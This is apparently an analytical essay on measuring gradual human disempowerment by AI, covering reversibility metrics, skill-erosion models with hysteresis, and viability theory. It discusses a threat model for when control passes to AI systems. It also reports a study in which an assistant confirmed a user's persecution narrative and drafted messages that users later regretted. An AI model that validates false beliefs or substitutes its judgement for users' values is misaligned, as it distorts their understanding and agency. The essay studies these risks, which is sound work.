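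Labour's share of income can fall without any worker becoming poorer. In an economy that pays 60 units to workers and 40 to owners of capital, labour's share drops from 60% to 30% if AI adds 100 units to the owners' income and changes nothing else. The share can also stay the same despite a real loss to workers. If half the workers lose their jobs and the other half receive double pay, the share stays at 60%, although half the workforce can no longer strike.

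A low labour share is also weaker evidence that people have lost influence in a country where most citizens own stock and vote on how companies behave than in one where a few families own nearly everything. The labour share measures influence best when wages are people's main source of income and employers cannot easily do without workers.

### Decisions that people can still reverse

A more direct measure would be the share of important decisions that people can undo. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define φ as the fraction of a system's decisions that take effect with no real chance of being reversed from outside, so the reversible share is 1 − φ. They want φ to be zero for AI decisions that would be very hard to reverse, such as using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure or releasing software that copies itself. Their paper is theoretical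 and gives no measured values.

A simple percentage of reversible decisions would depend heavily on what counts as a decision. If an organization's AI makes 990 refunds that staff can cancel and 10 arms shipments that they cannot, 99% of its decisions are reversible. Formal powers to overturn decisions can also mislead, because an official who may overturn any of 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Auditors could get a better figure by trying to reverse a sample of decisions and recording how often they succeed and how much time and money it takes.

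Shu and Wei also propose a condition for when control has passed to AI. They score each AI system and human institution by multiplying the rate of its decisions by their average impact, their reach and φ. Control passes when one AI system scores higher than every human institution and has some authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion.

This condition could detect a single dominant system but would miss a gradual loss of control to many small ones. If 1,000 AI systems each score 1 and 10 human institutions each score 2, the AI systems hold 1,000 of the 1,020 points. But no AI system outscores a human institution, so the condition classifies the society as governed by humans. Adding up the AI scores would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to choose the total at which control passes to AI.

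### Time to restore a function without AI

A hospital, court or tax office could switch off its AI systems and time how long it takes to resume acceptable service without them, much as engineers test backup equipment by switching off the main supply. None of the AI risk models and definitions above includes a measured restoration time, so this indicator has no baseline yet.

Any such test needs a definition of acceptable service. Suppose a benefits office once employed 200 caseworkers to decide 100,000 claims a year, or 500 each. With AI, it now decides 300,000 claims a year and employs 40 caseworkers. If the AI stops, those caseworkers can decide 20,000 claims a year, about 7% of the current number. The office would need 160 more caseworkers to return to its old volume and 560 more to match its current one. It might return to the old volume in a year but never reach the current one without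 AI.

A drill in one office will also make restoration look too easy if the same problem could affect every office at once. One office can borrow staff or hire people who have recently retired, but hundreds of offices would compete for the same few people. Advance notice also makes restoration look easier, because managers can prepare. Restoration times would probably be more informative if auditors gave no warning and tested several connected organizations together.

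### Retained expertise

Restoring a service also depends on people who still know how to run it. The available employment data are a poor measure of that knowledge. According to heise online, the international report found early signs of falling demand for entry-level workers in creative professions, though overall employment may not be falling. Fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer experts later, but people without those jobs may still have their skills or learn elsewhere.

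Counting experts would give a late warning. A profession that 1,000 people join each year and stay in for 40 years has 40,000 members. If the number of entrants halves, the profession still has 35,000 members after ten years, only 12.5% fewer, and the number with more than ten years' experience has not changed. That number begins to fall only then, when rebuilding the profession would take another decade or more.

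Headcounts also cannot show whether experienced people still practise the skill, so studies of skill loss have to test that directly. Not every lost skill matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. The paper does not count this as disempowerment, because the person can still perceive the world accurately and act on their values. But a modeller might count the skill as a reserve in case the satellites fail.

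### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The group calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that do not reflect their own values, or act against those values. Since transcripts rarely show what users later did, the group mainly measured the potential for these effects.

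An automated tool rated the conversations. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, as when the assistant confirmed a user's story of being persecuted. It occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About 1 in 300 interactions showed a severely vulnerable user, and the researchers treated this vulnerability as making disempowerment more likely. Some users had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word. A few later regretted sending messages it had drafted, and one summary includes the quote "it wasn't me".

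In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The models had changed, but the kinds of people who gave ratings, or how much they trusted AI, might also have changed.

These rates are weak evidence of whether people can influence their institutions. Sharma and colleagues deliberately measure how well someone sees their circumstances and acts within them, whatever they are, so even a prisoner can count as empowered. Citizens who understood that their votes no longer mattered could do well on this measure. But someone who lets an assistant write a public comment that misstates their views counts as disempowered, even though they could have written it themselves.

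User satisfaction would be an even worse guide, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company or government that monitored only user ratings could see them improve as the problem grew.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the individual effects might lead to a wider loss. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Researchers could test part of this by giving both groups the same tasks, asking participants what they wanted to achieve, and checking whether the teams that win more business also depart further from those aims.

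## Does hysteresis show where erosion becomes failure?

A modeller who uses an indicator such as retained expertise still has to choose a cut-off and defend it. In several models published in 2026, the equations themselves seem to provide one. In these models, relying on AI erodes people's skills, which makes them rely on it more. Past a certain point, the loss persists even after its original cause is gone. A modeller could count a trajectory as a failure once it passes that point.

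This proposal relies on hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions, so removing the cause of a decline does not undo the decline.

### How a decline can outlast its cause

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso et al., 2026) describes a population in which each person works either alone or with AI and tends to copy people who are doing better. Working alone builds skill and brings a reward proportional to it. Working with AI lets skill fade and brings a fixed benefit, minus a penalty that grows as more people produce similar work with the same tools. Suppose an expert's unaided work is worth 1, and the benefit of AI starts low and rises slowly.

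In the simplest version of the model, nearly everyone keeps working alone until the benefit reaches about 0.93. Adoption then jumps to nearly 100% and average skill collapses. If the benefit falls to 0.90, or even 0.60, hardly anyone returns to working alone, because the former experts have lost the skill that made it worthwhile. People go back to working alone only when the benefit drops below about 0.33.

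When the benefit is between 0.33 and 0.93, the population has two possible stable states, and which one it is in depends on its history. At a benefit of 0.60, about 0.5% of people use AI in one stable state and about 99% do in the other. After a small disturbance, the population returns to the state it was in. A third state, at about 53%, is unstable. If skills have had time to adjust, a population with slightly fewer AI users than that drifts back to unaided work, and one with slightly more drifts towards full adoption.

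A basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system, left alone, settles into the same long-run state. In this model, the upper basin leads to high skill and the lower basin leads to low skill. The boundary between them passes through the unstable state. Under the proposed criterion, the failure set A is the lower basin, so a trajectory fails when it crosses the boundary, even if most people still have their skills. The criterion also classifies a history that is still declining at the horizon, because it depends on the long-run state the history is heading toward.

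The criterion requires two stable states, and skill loss alone does not produce them. The loss must make AI more attractive by more than the penalty for similar work makes it less attractive. With the parameters above, two stable states are possible only if people who use AI permanently would lose more than about 27% of an expert's skill. The requirement is stricter if people stick with one way of working for long periods, because those who work alone then stay skilled and remain worth copying. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill separately and let skills adapt about as fast as people changed their way of working, the range with two stable states shrank to 0.79–0.96. When skills adapted about three times as fast as people switched, the range disappeared.

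### The enrichment paradox

A model by Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, leads to a more drastic kind of loss. It has two variables, both between 0 and 1: human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. They change according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄.

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves and forget at a rate β in proportion to what they delegate. The term ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no capability start learning. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person, and it grows faster when average delegation in the population, D̄, is high, because people follow their peers.

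If everyone is alike, the system has these resting points:

- Full capability and no delegation (H = 1, D = 0), which is stable as long as K is below 1.
- No capability and full delegation (H = 0, D = 1), which is always stable.
- No capability and no delegation, which is unstable and exists only if ε is exactly zero.
- A mixed state with some capability and some delegation, which is unstable and lies on the boundary between the two basins.

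When K reaches 1, the mixed state merges with the state of full capability, which stops being stable and leaves complete dependence as the only stable outcome.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 individuals who follow these rules with some randomness, for 200 steps at each of 50 values of K. Average final capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They call the point of steepest decline, about K = 0.85, the critical capability K*. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilize predator and prey populations.

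In the equations alone, the state of full capability remains stable until K = 1. The simulation gives a lower K* of 0.85 because random fluctuations push individuals over the boundary earlier. K* therefore depends on how large the fluctuations are and probably on how long the simulation runs. It may also depend on the simulated people's starting capability of about 0.8, which is already slightly worse than an AI at 0.85. Changing the other parameters gave values of K* from about 0.82 to 0.92.

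To estimate K for real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four professional and academic tests by the scores of human experts, with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. A system that matched the experts on all four tests would have a K of 1, where the upper basin no longer exists. Every history with any delegation would then count as a failure under the criterion from its first day.

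### Can skill grow back from nothing?

The learning term in the first equation contains the factor H + ε. If ε is zero and capability H reaches zero, learning stops for good, even if someone removes the AI. With ε at 0.01, learning restarts, but very slowly at first. Park and colleagues state that, with a learning rate α of 0.05 and no AI, capability would take about 2,000 time units to rise from 0 to 0.5. Solving their equation gives about 92, and a sensitivity analysis in the same paper gives 78. The larger figure seems to come from the initial rate of learning, which soon increases as H grows. Their warning that a decade of delegation could take centuries to undo appears to rest on that larger figure.

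The form of the learning term matters even more than the value of ε. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, practice closes a constant fraction of the gap between a person's skill and full skill, so beginners improve fastest. At the same rate of 0.05, skill then rises from 0 to 0.5 in about 14 time units. The choice of learning rule therefore determines whether a complete loss of skill is brief or nearly permanent.

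A near-permanent loss of skill is hard to believe in an individual, because every expert once started with none. Park and colleagues suggest a higher ε of 0.25 for a person, which cuts the recovery time to 28, because a person keeps some memory of what they once knew. They reserve the low value for institutions, where near-permanent loss is more plausible because people can learn a skill from nothing only if teachers, manuals and training places still exist. But none of the data they used measures how institutions lose or rebuild those things.

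### What the skill studies measured

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate β using one result from each of four earlier studies. Bastani and colleagues studied school students who used GPT-4 for mathematics, Budzyn and colleagues studied endoscopists (doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera), Dahmani and Bohbot studied people who navigate with GPS, and Casner and Schooler studied airline pilots. The last column shows how long capability would take to halve under full delegation at the fitted rate.

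| Skill | Result | Decline used in the model | Period | β | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Students with unrestricted GPT-4 scored lower than a control group on exams without it | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Endoscopy | 19 experienced doctors found fewer growths once the AI was gone | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | 8 months |
| Navigation | Greater GPS use went with a larger decline in spatial memory (correlation of −0.68) | About 30% | 3 years | 0.01 per month | 6 years |
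| Flying | 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness | 38% | About 20 years | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

The first two results directly compare unaided performance, but the other two require an inference about how much ability was lost. The 30% is an interpretation of a correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together, not how far memory fell. A failure rate of 38% does not mean that the average pilot lost 38% of their ability, although Park and colleagues argue that it is a fair approximation because the pilots had previously mastered these tasks.

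The model has one free parameter for each of the four studies, and each study supplies one number, so the model was bound to fit them all. Simple exponential decay would have fitted them equally well. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that current evidence supports "the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions", which include the two stable states and K*.

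They see preliminary support for two basins in another group of students, who used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers and whose performance did not fall. But people who keep practising would also be expected to forget less if there were only one basin. To show that there are two, researchers would have to take AI away from people who had lost a skill and find that some recovered while those who had lost more of it did not.

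Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to 102 national PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. Three parameters accounted for 95% of the variation. However, the OECD average fell only from 0.64 in 2003 to 0.60 in 2022 on the model's scale, so the scores provide no evidence about what happens near zero. Many other things also affected schools over those years, including the pandemic.

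### One exposure from beginning to end

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) first used "hysteresis" to mean something weaker than a second stable state. In the June 2026 version of its model, AI assistance makes a person's thinking more rigid, and the rigidity fades at a constant percentage rate once the assistance stops. Recovery takes time but is complete, however long the person used the assistance.

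A revised version of the paper has a true threshold. It tracks adaptive capacity z, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring solutions for themselves. If a is the level of AI assistance, from 0 to 1, the amount of exploration is s = 0.85 − 0.60a. With the parameters of Battu's numerical example, capacity changes according to

dz/dt = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z.

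Zero is always a resting point for capacity. The equation's other resting points are a high state and an unstable threshold, which move closer together as AI assistance increases until both disappear.

| AI assistance | Unstable threshold | High state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Above 0.583 | None | None |

In the example, assistance rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 42% of the horizon, stays there until 58%, and then falls steadily back to 0. Capacity starts at 0.95. When the equation is run over a horizon of 100 time units, capacity declines gently at first. At time 24.5 assistance passes 0.583 and the high state disappears, with capacity still at about 0.65. Capacity then falls faster and is practically zero when assistance peaks at time 42. At time 75.5 assistance drops below 0.583 and the high state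 exists again, but capacity is far below the threshold for reaching it. Capacity is still practically zero when assistance returns to 0 at time 100.

The date of failure in this history depends on which conditions define the basin, so a modeller who uses the criterion has to specify them. Under the conditions at time 24.5, every state leads to zero, so the trajectory has entered the lower basin. But switching off the AI at that moment would still allow capacity to recover fully, because capacity is 0.65, well above the threshold of 0.05 that applies without AI. Capacity does not fall below that threshold until about time 36, so a society that can withdraw AI at once has its last chance about 11 time units after the crossing. A society that can only reduce assistance gradually has to begin sooner.

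Whether the loss is permanent also depends on one exponent. Because of the z² term, someone with half the capacity rebuilds it at a quarter of the speed, ignoring the effect of the ceiling. If the exponent were 1 instead of 2, the same exposure would reduce capacity to about 0.25 during full assistance, but it would recover to about 0.96 afterwards. Battu states that the threshold requires an exponent above 1, and describes the numbers as illustrative, not as calibrated estimates.

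### Relearning decides whether people can return

In some models people can always regain their skills with practice, but the loss lasts because too few choose to practise. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a model similar to Frigerio and colleagues' to work out when such a population can return to unaided work.

Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, and one person stops using it. This holdout does badly at first. Their skill grows as they practise, and others may copy them if they do well enough, but they may give up and return to AI. Unaided work spreads if each holdout wins over more than one other person, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is worth more than AI-assisted work.

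Faster relearning raises that average. On a scale where expert work is worth 1, the population in Lambiotte's main example could return only if AI-assisted work was worth less than 0.32. When people relearned twice as fast, this limit rose to 0.49. The speed of forgetting didn't affect this limit, because a holdout who starts with no skill has none to forget.

Forgetting instead determines how easily a population with two possible futures tips towards dependence. The faster people lose their skills, the fewer AI users it takes to draw in everyone else. With AI-assisted work worth 0.6, the tipping point (the unstable state) was at 71% adoption when people forgot slowly, 59% when they forgot twice as fast, and 48% when they forgot four times as fast.

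A temporary advantage for AI can also lock a population into using it. Lambiotte added some random experimentation to the model and raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time, as might happen during a period of low prices. After 15 time units, the population went back to unaided work in all 20 simulations. After 16, it stayed with AI in 30% of simulations, and after 17, in all of them. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is about four months. Faster forgetting shortened the time needed. Lambiotte counted a population as locked in if most people still used AI 400 units later, which would be nearly eight years, and notes that chance fluctuations would eventually end the lock-in in any finite population.

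Populations with the same averages can end up in opposite states. Lambiotte started several populations with 70% of people using AI and a mean skill of 0.6. They returned to unaided work when the people working without AI held much of the skill, but ended with everyone using AI when AI users held most of it. The same amount of skill had about three times as much influence on the outcome if it belonged to someone who worked without AI, since AI users kept losing theirs. So national figures for AI use and average ability would not be enough to tell which basin a society is in. The model would also have to track who has the skills and how unevenly they are spread.

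### A boundary that moves

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who has a skill level and a share of tasks they delegate to an AI. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. The learner delegates more whenever the AI outperforms them, and less whenever it performs worse. This model also has two stable states, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve separates their basins. For each skill level, the curve gives the largest share of tasks a learner can delegate and still end up skilled.

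One point on the curve has a simple formula. If the AI's skill is A, from 0 to 1, and Δ measures how fast unused skill decays, a learner who is exactly as good as the AI can delegate up to

(1 − A) / (1 − A + ΔA).

With Δ = 2, the value in the paper's illustrations, this share is 33% when A = 0.5, 11% when A = 0.8 and 5% when A = 0.9. Less skilled learners can never delegate more than this share.

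A learner with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% of their tasks is heading for full skill if the AI's skill is also 0.5, because the limit on delegation is then 33%. If the AI's skill jumps to 0.8, the limit for this learner falls to at most 11%. The learner is then in the lower basin and heading for complete dependence, without having changed anything they do. As the AI's skill approaches 1, the lower basin expands to include nearly every possible starting state.

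Someone in the upper basin with today's AI may be in the lower basin with next year's, so a modeller who applies the criterion over several decades must forecast AI capability as well as human behaviour. The boundary can also move the other way. Huang and Vishnoi show that penalizing delegation, or penalizing people for AI-generated work, enlarges the upper basin. A trajectory already classed as a failure could then be on the safe side again.

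### Is crossing the boundary a failure?

A basin describes where a system goes if nobody changes the rules, so crossing its boundary does not show that people cannot return. In Battu's example, capacity is practically zero at time 100, but the threshold without AI is only 0.05. A training programme that rebuilt slightly more than a twentieth of full capacity would be enough, and capacity would then grow to 0.95 without further help. Hysteresis makes the return cost something, and the cost may be small or enormous. (Sahoo's reversibility threshold is about that cost, while a viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action keeps a system acceptable indefinitely, takes deliberate action into account.)

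Conversely, a loss can be permanent in a system with only one basin. Huang and Vishnoi's model has a single stable state if the share of delegated tasks is fixed, for instance because an employer requires it. With Δ = 2 and 90% of tasks delegated, skill settles at about 5% of its maximum from any starting point. If the employer dropped the requirement and the workers stopped delegating, their skill would grow back. But if competition keeps employers from ever dropping it, the loss lasts as long as it would with hysteresis. Because there is no boundary to cross, the loss would never count as a failure under the criterion.

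Gradual disempowerment might follow this second pattern. If competition keeps pushing companies and countries to replace people, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the cause of the decline may never go away. A criterion based on what happens after the cause disappears would then never apply.

A population can also cross a boundary without much harm, as most people may have done with mental arithmetic. Park and colleagues attribute this to the technology's scope. They estimate that calculators replace about 1% of cognitive tasks, whereas AI might replace 80%. But then someone still has to judge which skills, and how many, people can lose before it counts as failure, and the criterion was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

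A larger problem is that these models describe skill and reliance on AI among learners, workers or populations of users, but leave out wages, taxes, elections and police. Battu lists strategic firms and the political economy of automation among the model's omissions. A population might lose many of its skills and still be able to vote out a government. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose their influence because employers and governments no longer need them. This might happen even to highly skilled people, so the upper basin in a model of skills could contain societies that are already disempowered.

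Political versions of these feedbacks may well exist. For example, citizens with less influence could find it harder to defend what remains, just as people with less skill gain less from working alone. To apply the basin criterion to disempowerment, a modeller would need equations for influence and evidence that they have two stable states. The skill models show how to write such equations and how much the answer depends on details such as an exponent, but they do not provide that evidence.

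### Could anyone see the boundary coming?

Park and colleagues suggest watching for early-warning signals, which ecologists have studied in other systems that change suddenly. As a stable state gets closer to disappearing, the forces that pull the system back to it weaken, so the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances and its ordinary fluctuations grow.

In Battu's model, recovery from a small dip in capacity slows as AI assistance increases. The dip shrinks by half in 0.24 time units without assistance, 1.0 units when assistance is at 0.50, and 1.9 units when it is at 0.55, shortly before the high state disappears. An organization could test its staff without AI after each outage or holiday and record how quickly they return to their usual level. If that time grew from year to year, the organization would have a reason to add practice before performance collapsed.

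Such a signal would not show when the collapse will come or how severe it will be, and it could fail to appear at all. In the simulations that produced K*, random fluctuations tipped people into dependence while the state of full capability was still stable. Near that state, a person who does not delegate regains a little lost skill at the same speed for every value of K below 1, so measuring recovery speed would give no warning as AI improved.

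Fast changes leave little time to notice a warning. When Lambiotte raised the value of AI-assisted work very slowly, most people had adopted it by the time the value reached 0.86, close to the threshold of 0.82. When the value rose about 30 times faster, adoption did not pass one half until the value reached 1.11. For much of that time, the low-adoption state no longer existed, although most people were still working without AI. A decline without a tipping point, such as the one under fixed delegation, might produce no warning at all, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety.

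False alarms are possible too. Frigerio and colleagues found that when people stick to one way of working, the population can split into highly skilled people and people with almost no skill. Differences between people then grow even though hysteresis weakens. An analyst who saw only the wider spread in test scores could mistake this split for an approaching collapse.

Ordinary performance data would also be misleading. Huang and Vishnoi prove that AI assistance can improve a learner's results at first but later leave the learner worse off than if they had never used it. A better AI can prolong these apparent gains. Researchers would have to measure unaided skill separately, and they could not rely on tasks that people chose to do alone, since those may be the easy ones. Huang and Vishnoi propose banning AI on randomly chosen tasks.

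Battu suggests an experiment that would test for hysteresis more directly. Researchers would randomly assign teams to reach the same final level of AI assistance by different routes, for example by giving some a long period of heavy use first, and then test every team on unfamiliar problems without AI. If only current use mattered, the teams would do equally well. If the teams with heavy past use did worse but caught up on their own, that would show slow recovery. If the gap remained until a randomly assigned training programme closed it, that would be evidence of two basins, at least for the skills and teams in the experiment.

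## Can recoverability be computed, and recovery by whom?

A basin of attraction shows where a system goes if nobody intervenes. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, studies whether any permitted course of action can still lead to a good outcome from a given state. Engineers can often compute this, but only after listing the actions that somebody is able to take, which is the hard part for gradual disempowerment.

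### Staying safe and getting back

A car is heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car is still undamaged, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. With brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs only 25 metres, so it can still stop before the wall.

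Viability theory, developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators, generalizes this calculation. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within acceptable limits indefinitely. For the car, the kernel contains every combination of speed and distance from which the driver can stop in time. The car 30 metres from the wall is in the kernel only if it has the better brakes.

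In symbols, suppose the state x changes according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is an action from a permitted set U. If K is the set of acceptable states, then

Viab(K) = all starting states in K from which some choice of u over time keeps x in K forever.

The capture basin concerns reaching a state rather than staying in one. For a target set C,

Capt(C) = all starting states from which some choice of u over time brings x into C after a finite time.

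A damaged car is outside the viability kernel, but it is in the capture basin of "roadworthy" if a garage can repair it. The kernel is therefore relevant to preventing a loss of human influence, and the capture basin to reversing one.

A computer can find the kernel by elimination. It starts with a grid of acceptable states, deletes every state from which all permitted actions lead out of the remaining set, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard version of this method. The method generally keeps some states that do not belong in the kernel, so its errors make the system look safer than it is. The grid also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, a three-variable model has a million grid points and a ten-variable model has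 10²⁰.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) calls the states outside the kernel the losing set. It defines this set relative to the actions available for repairing a faulty controller, so adding actions can shrink it. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where the kernel grows when doctors gain treatments and shrinks when they lose them. With no treatments and an unlimited horizon, that paper's version of the kernel becomes an ordinary basin of attraction.

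### Shelters, lakes and backwaters

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, sort states by whether people can reach or keep a good outcome, and by how much effort that takes. They picture humanity in a boat on a river that is partly in the sun (acceptable) and partly in the dark (unacceptable). Rowing stands for deliberate management. The boat drifts with the current unless the crew row, and in some places the current is too strong to row against.

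| Region | What the crew can do |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Stay in the sun forever without rowing |
| Glade | Row to a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | Stay in the sun by rowing again and again, or reach a shelter by going through the dark |
| Rest of the upstream | Reach a shelter, but only after some time in the dark |
| Backwater | Stay in the sun by rowing again and again, but never reach a shelter |
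| Rest of the downstream | Reach a backwater after some time in the dark, but never a shelter |
| Eddy | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
| Abyss | Perhaps see the sun for a while, but end up in the dark for good |
| Trench | Never reach the sun again |

Measurements of present conditions may not distinguish a shelter from a backwater, because the difference appears when management stops. Heitzig and colleagues describe a "machine world" in which people control nature down to the smallest detail. They can live well there indefinitely but can never stop managing it, because the ecosystem has changed irreversibly. Similarly, a society might keep its influence over AI only by renewing its laws every time the technology changes. It would be in a backwater if it had no way to reach a state that needed less effort.

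### A clean technology that can still catch up

One model in the same paper has a dirty and a clean technology for making the same product. Each becomes cheaper as producers gain experience with it. If producers start with more experience of the dirty technology, it is cheaper and sells better, which increases its lead. The acceptable states are those with dirty production below a limit. The only management option is a government subsidy that halves the clean technology's cost factor.

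Let r be the total amount ever produced with the clean technology, divided by the total for the dirty one. With the values that Heitzig and colleagues chose, their equations imply that

current clean production / current dirty production = r^2.5 without the subsidy, and 32 × r^2.5 with it.

The clean technology catches up whenever this ratio is larger than r. This requires r to be above 1 without the subsidy, but only above about 0.099 with it.

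Suppose producers have made 100 units with the dirty technology and 20 with the clean one, so r is 0.2. Without a subsidy, they make fewer than 2 clean units for every 100 dirty ones, and the clean technology dies out. A modeller using the basin criterion would already count this economy as lost. With the subsidy, producers make 57 clean units for every 100 dirty ones, and r rises. Once the economy reaches the shelter, the government can end the subsidy.

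The same subsidy works only if the government introduces it before total dirty production reaches about 210 units. By then, r has dropped below the subsidy's threshold of 0.099. A stronger subsidy that cut the cost factor to a quarter would still work, because its threshold is about 0.01.

In this model, the shelter consists of states with plenty of clean experience. The glade lies just below it, followed by the rest of the upstream, where the subsidy works but dirty production exceeds the limit for a time. Only a trench and an abyss lie below the 0.099 threshold. An economy in the abyss still meets the limit on dirty production today, but the available subsidy can no longer stop it from exceeding the limit permanently.

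Kittel and colleagues applied the same scheme to a simple model of climate change, economic output and experience with renewable energy. Their estimate of the world's position in the mid-2010s fell in a lake with a deadline. In the model, people could restrict growth to stay below the carbon limit and above the minimum level of output, but they would have to manage the economy forever. Or they could speed up the move to renewables and reach a shelter, but they would exceed the carbon limit on the way. Several parameters were coarse guesses, so the result is more useful for understanding the kind of choice people may face than for locating the world's actual position.

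### Adding chance

So far, the effect of each action has been certain. If actions can fail, very few states are completely safe or completely lost, so the modeller has to calculate probabilities.

*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) defines a stochastic viability kernel as the set of states from which some policy (a rule that selects an action for each situation) keeps the system acceptable until a horizon T with a probability of at least β. In the paper's example, a whole number must stay between −1 and 1. Each period, the controller has to add or subtract 1, and a random disturbance has a 1% chance of adding 1 and a 1% chance of subtracting 1. When the number is 0, the controller has to move it to −1 or 1, and a disturbance in the same direction then pushes it out of range.

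Doyen and De Lara report that a controller who starts at 0 has about a 67% chance of lasting 40 periods. The rules they state give about 82%. The number is at 0 only about every second period, so the controller runs the 1% risk about 20 times, and 0.99²⁰ is 0.82. Their broader point still holds, because small risks accumulate. The chance of lasting 200 periods is about 37%, and the chance of lasting forever is zero. In a model with such disturbances, a modeller has to replace "indefinitely" with a stated horizon.

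For recovery, the corresponding calculation comes from Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*. They look for the policy with the best chance of reaching a target before the system enters a "cemetery set", where the process ends. An investor, for example, may want to reach a certain level of wealth without first falling below a minimum. Let V(x) be the highest probability that any permitted policy achieves from state x. It is 1 in the target and 0 in the cemetery set. Everywhere else,

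V(x) = the maximum, over the actions a in A(x), of the sum over next states y of P(y | x, a) × V(y).

Here A(x) is the set of actions available in state x, and P(y | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to y. The formula takes each available action, averages V over the states it might lead to, and keeps the best result.

V(x) is the recoverability of state x for whoever can take those actions. The point of no return is the first moment when V falls below the lowest probability of recovery the modeller will accept. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses a version in which the system must reach the target within a time T. If nothing is random, the problem reduces to finding a capture basin, as *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) explains.

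### Five levels of control

An invented example shows how the calculation works. Let human control have five levels, from 0 (lost) to 4 (restored). Each recovery effort either succeeds and raises control by one level or fails and lowers it by one. It succeeds with probability 0.8 at level 3, 0.5 at level 2 and 0.2 at level 1. If V₃, V₂ and V₁ are the chances of reaching level 4 before level 0, then

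V₃ = 0.8 + 0.2 V₂

V₂ = 0.5 V₃ + 0.5 V₁

V₁ = 0.2 V₂.

The solution is V₃ = 0.9, V₂ = 0.5 and V₁ = 0.1. For a weaker actor, whose efforts succeed with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same method gives about 0.69, 0.22 and 0.02. At level 2, a single effort by the weaker actor is 60% as likely to succeed as the stronger actor's, but its chance of full recovery is less than half as large, because recovery takes several successes.

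Now suppose that nobody makes an effort at first and control falls from level 4 by one level every ten years. It reaches level 3 in year 10 and is completely lost in year 40. The table shows when each actor passes the point of no return.

| Lowest acceptable chance of recovery | Stronger actor | Weaker actor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Year 20 | Year 10 |
| 50% | Year 30 | Year 20 |
| 20% | Year 30 | Year 30 |
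| 5% | Year 40 | Year 30 |

The point of no return for the same decline can come as early as year 10 or as late as year 40. The dates move in jumps because the example has only five levels. If the modeller required 51% instead of 50%, the stronger actor's date would move from year 30 to year 20.

A deadline can also lower the chance of recovery. If the stronger actor has time for only two efforts at level 2, both must succeed, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% instead of 50%.

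In this example, recovery means reaching level 4 once, even if control starts falling again the next day. Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant set a stricter condition in *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* (2013). They identify robust states, in which the system has a high probability of remaining acceptable for a long time. Their "probability of resilience" is the highest achievable probability of reaching a robust state within the horizon. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) also allows conditions on a whole history, which a modeller could use to limit the total years people spend without control.

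### The climate's point of no return

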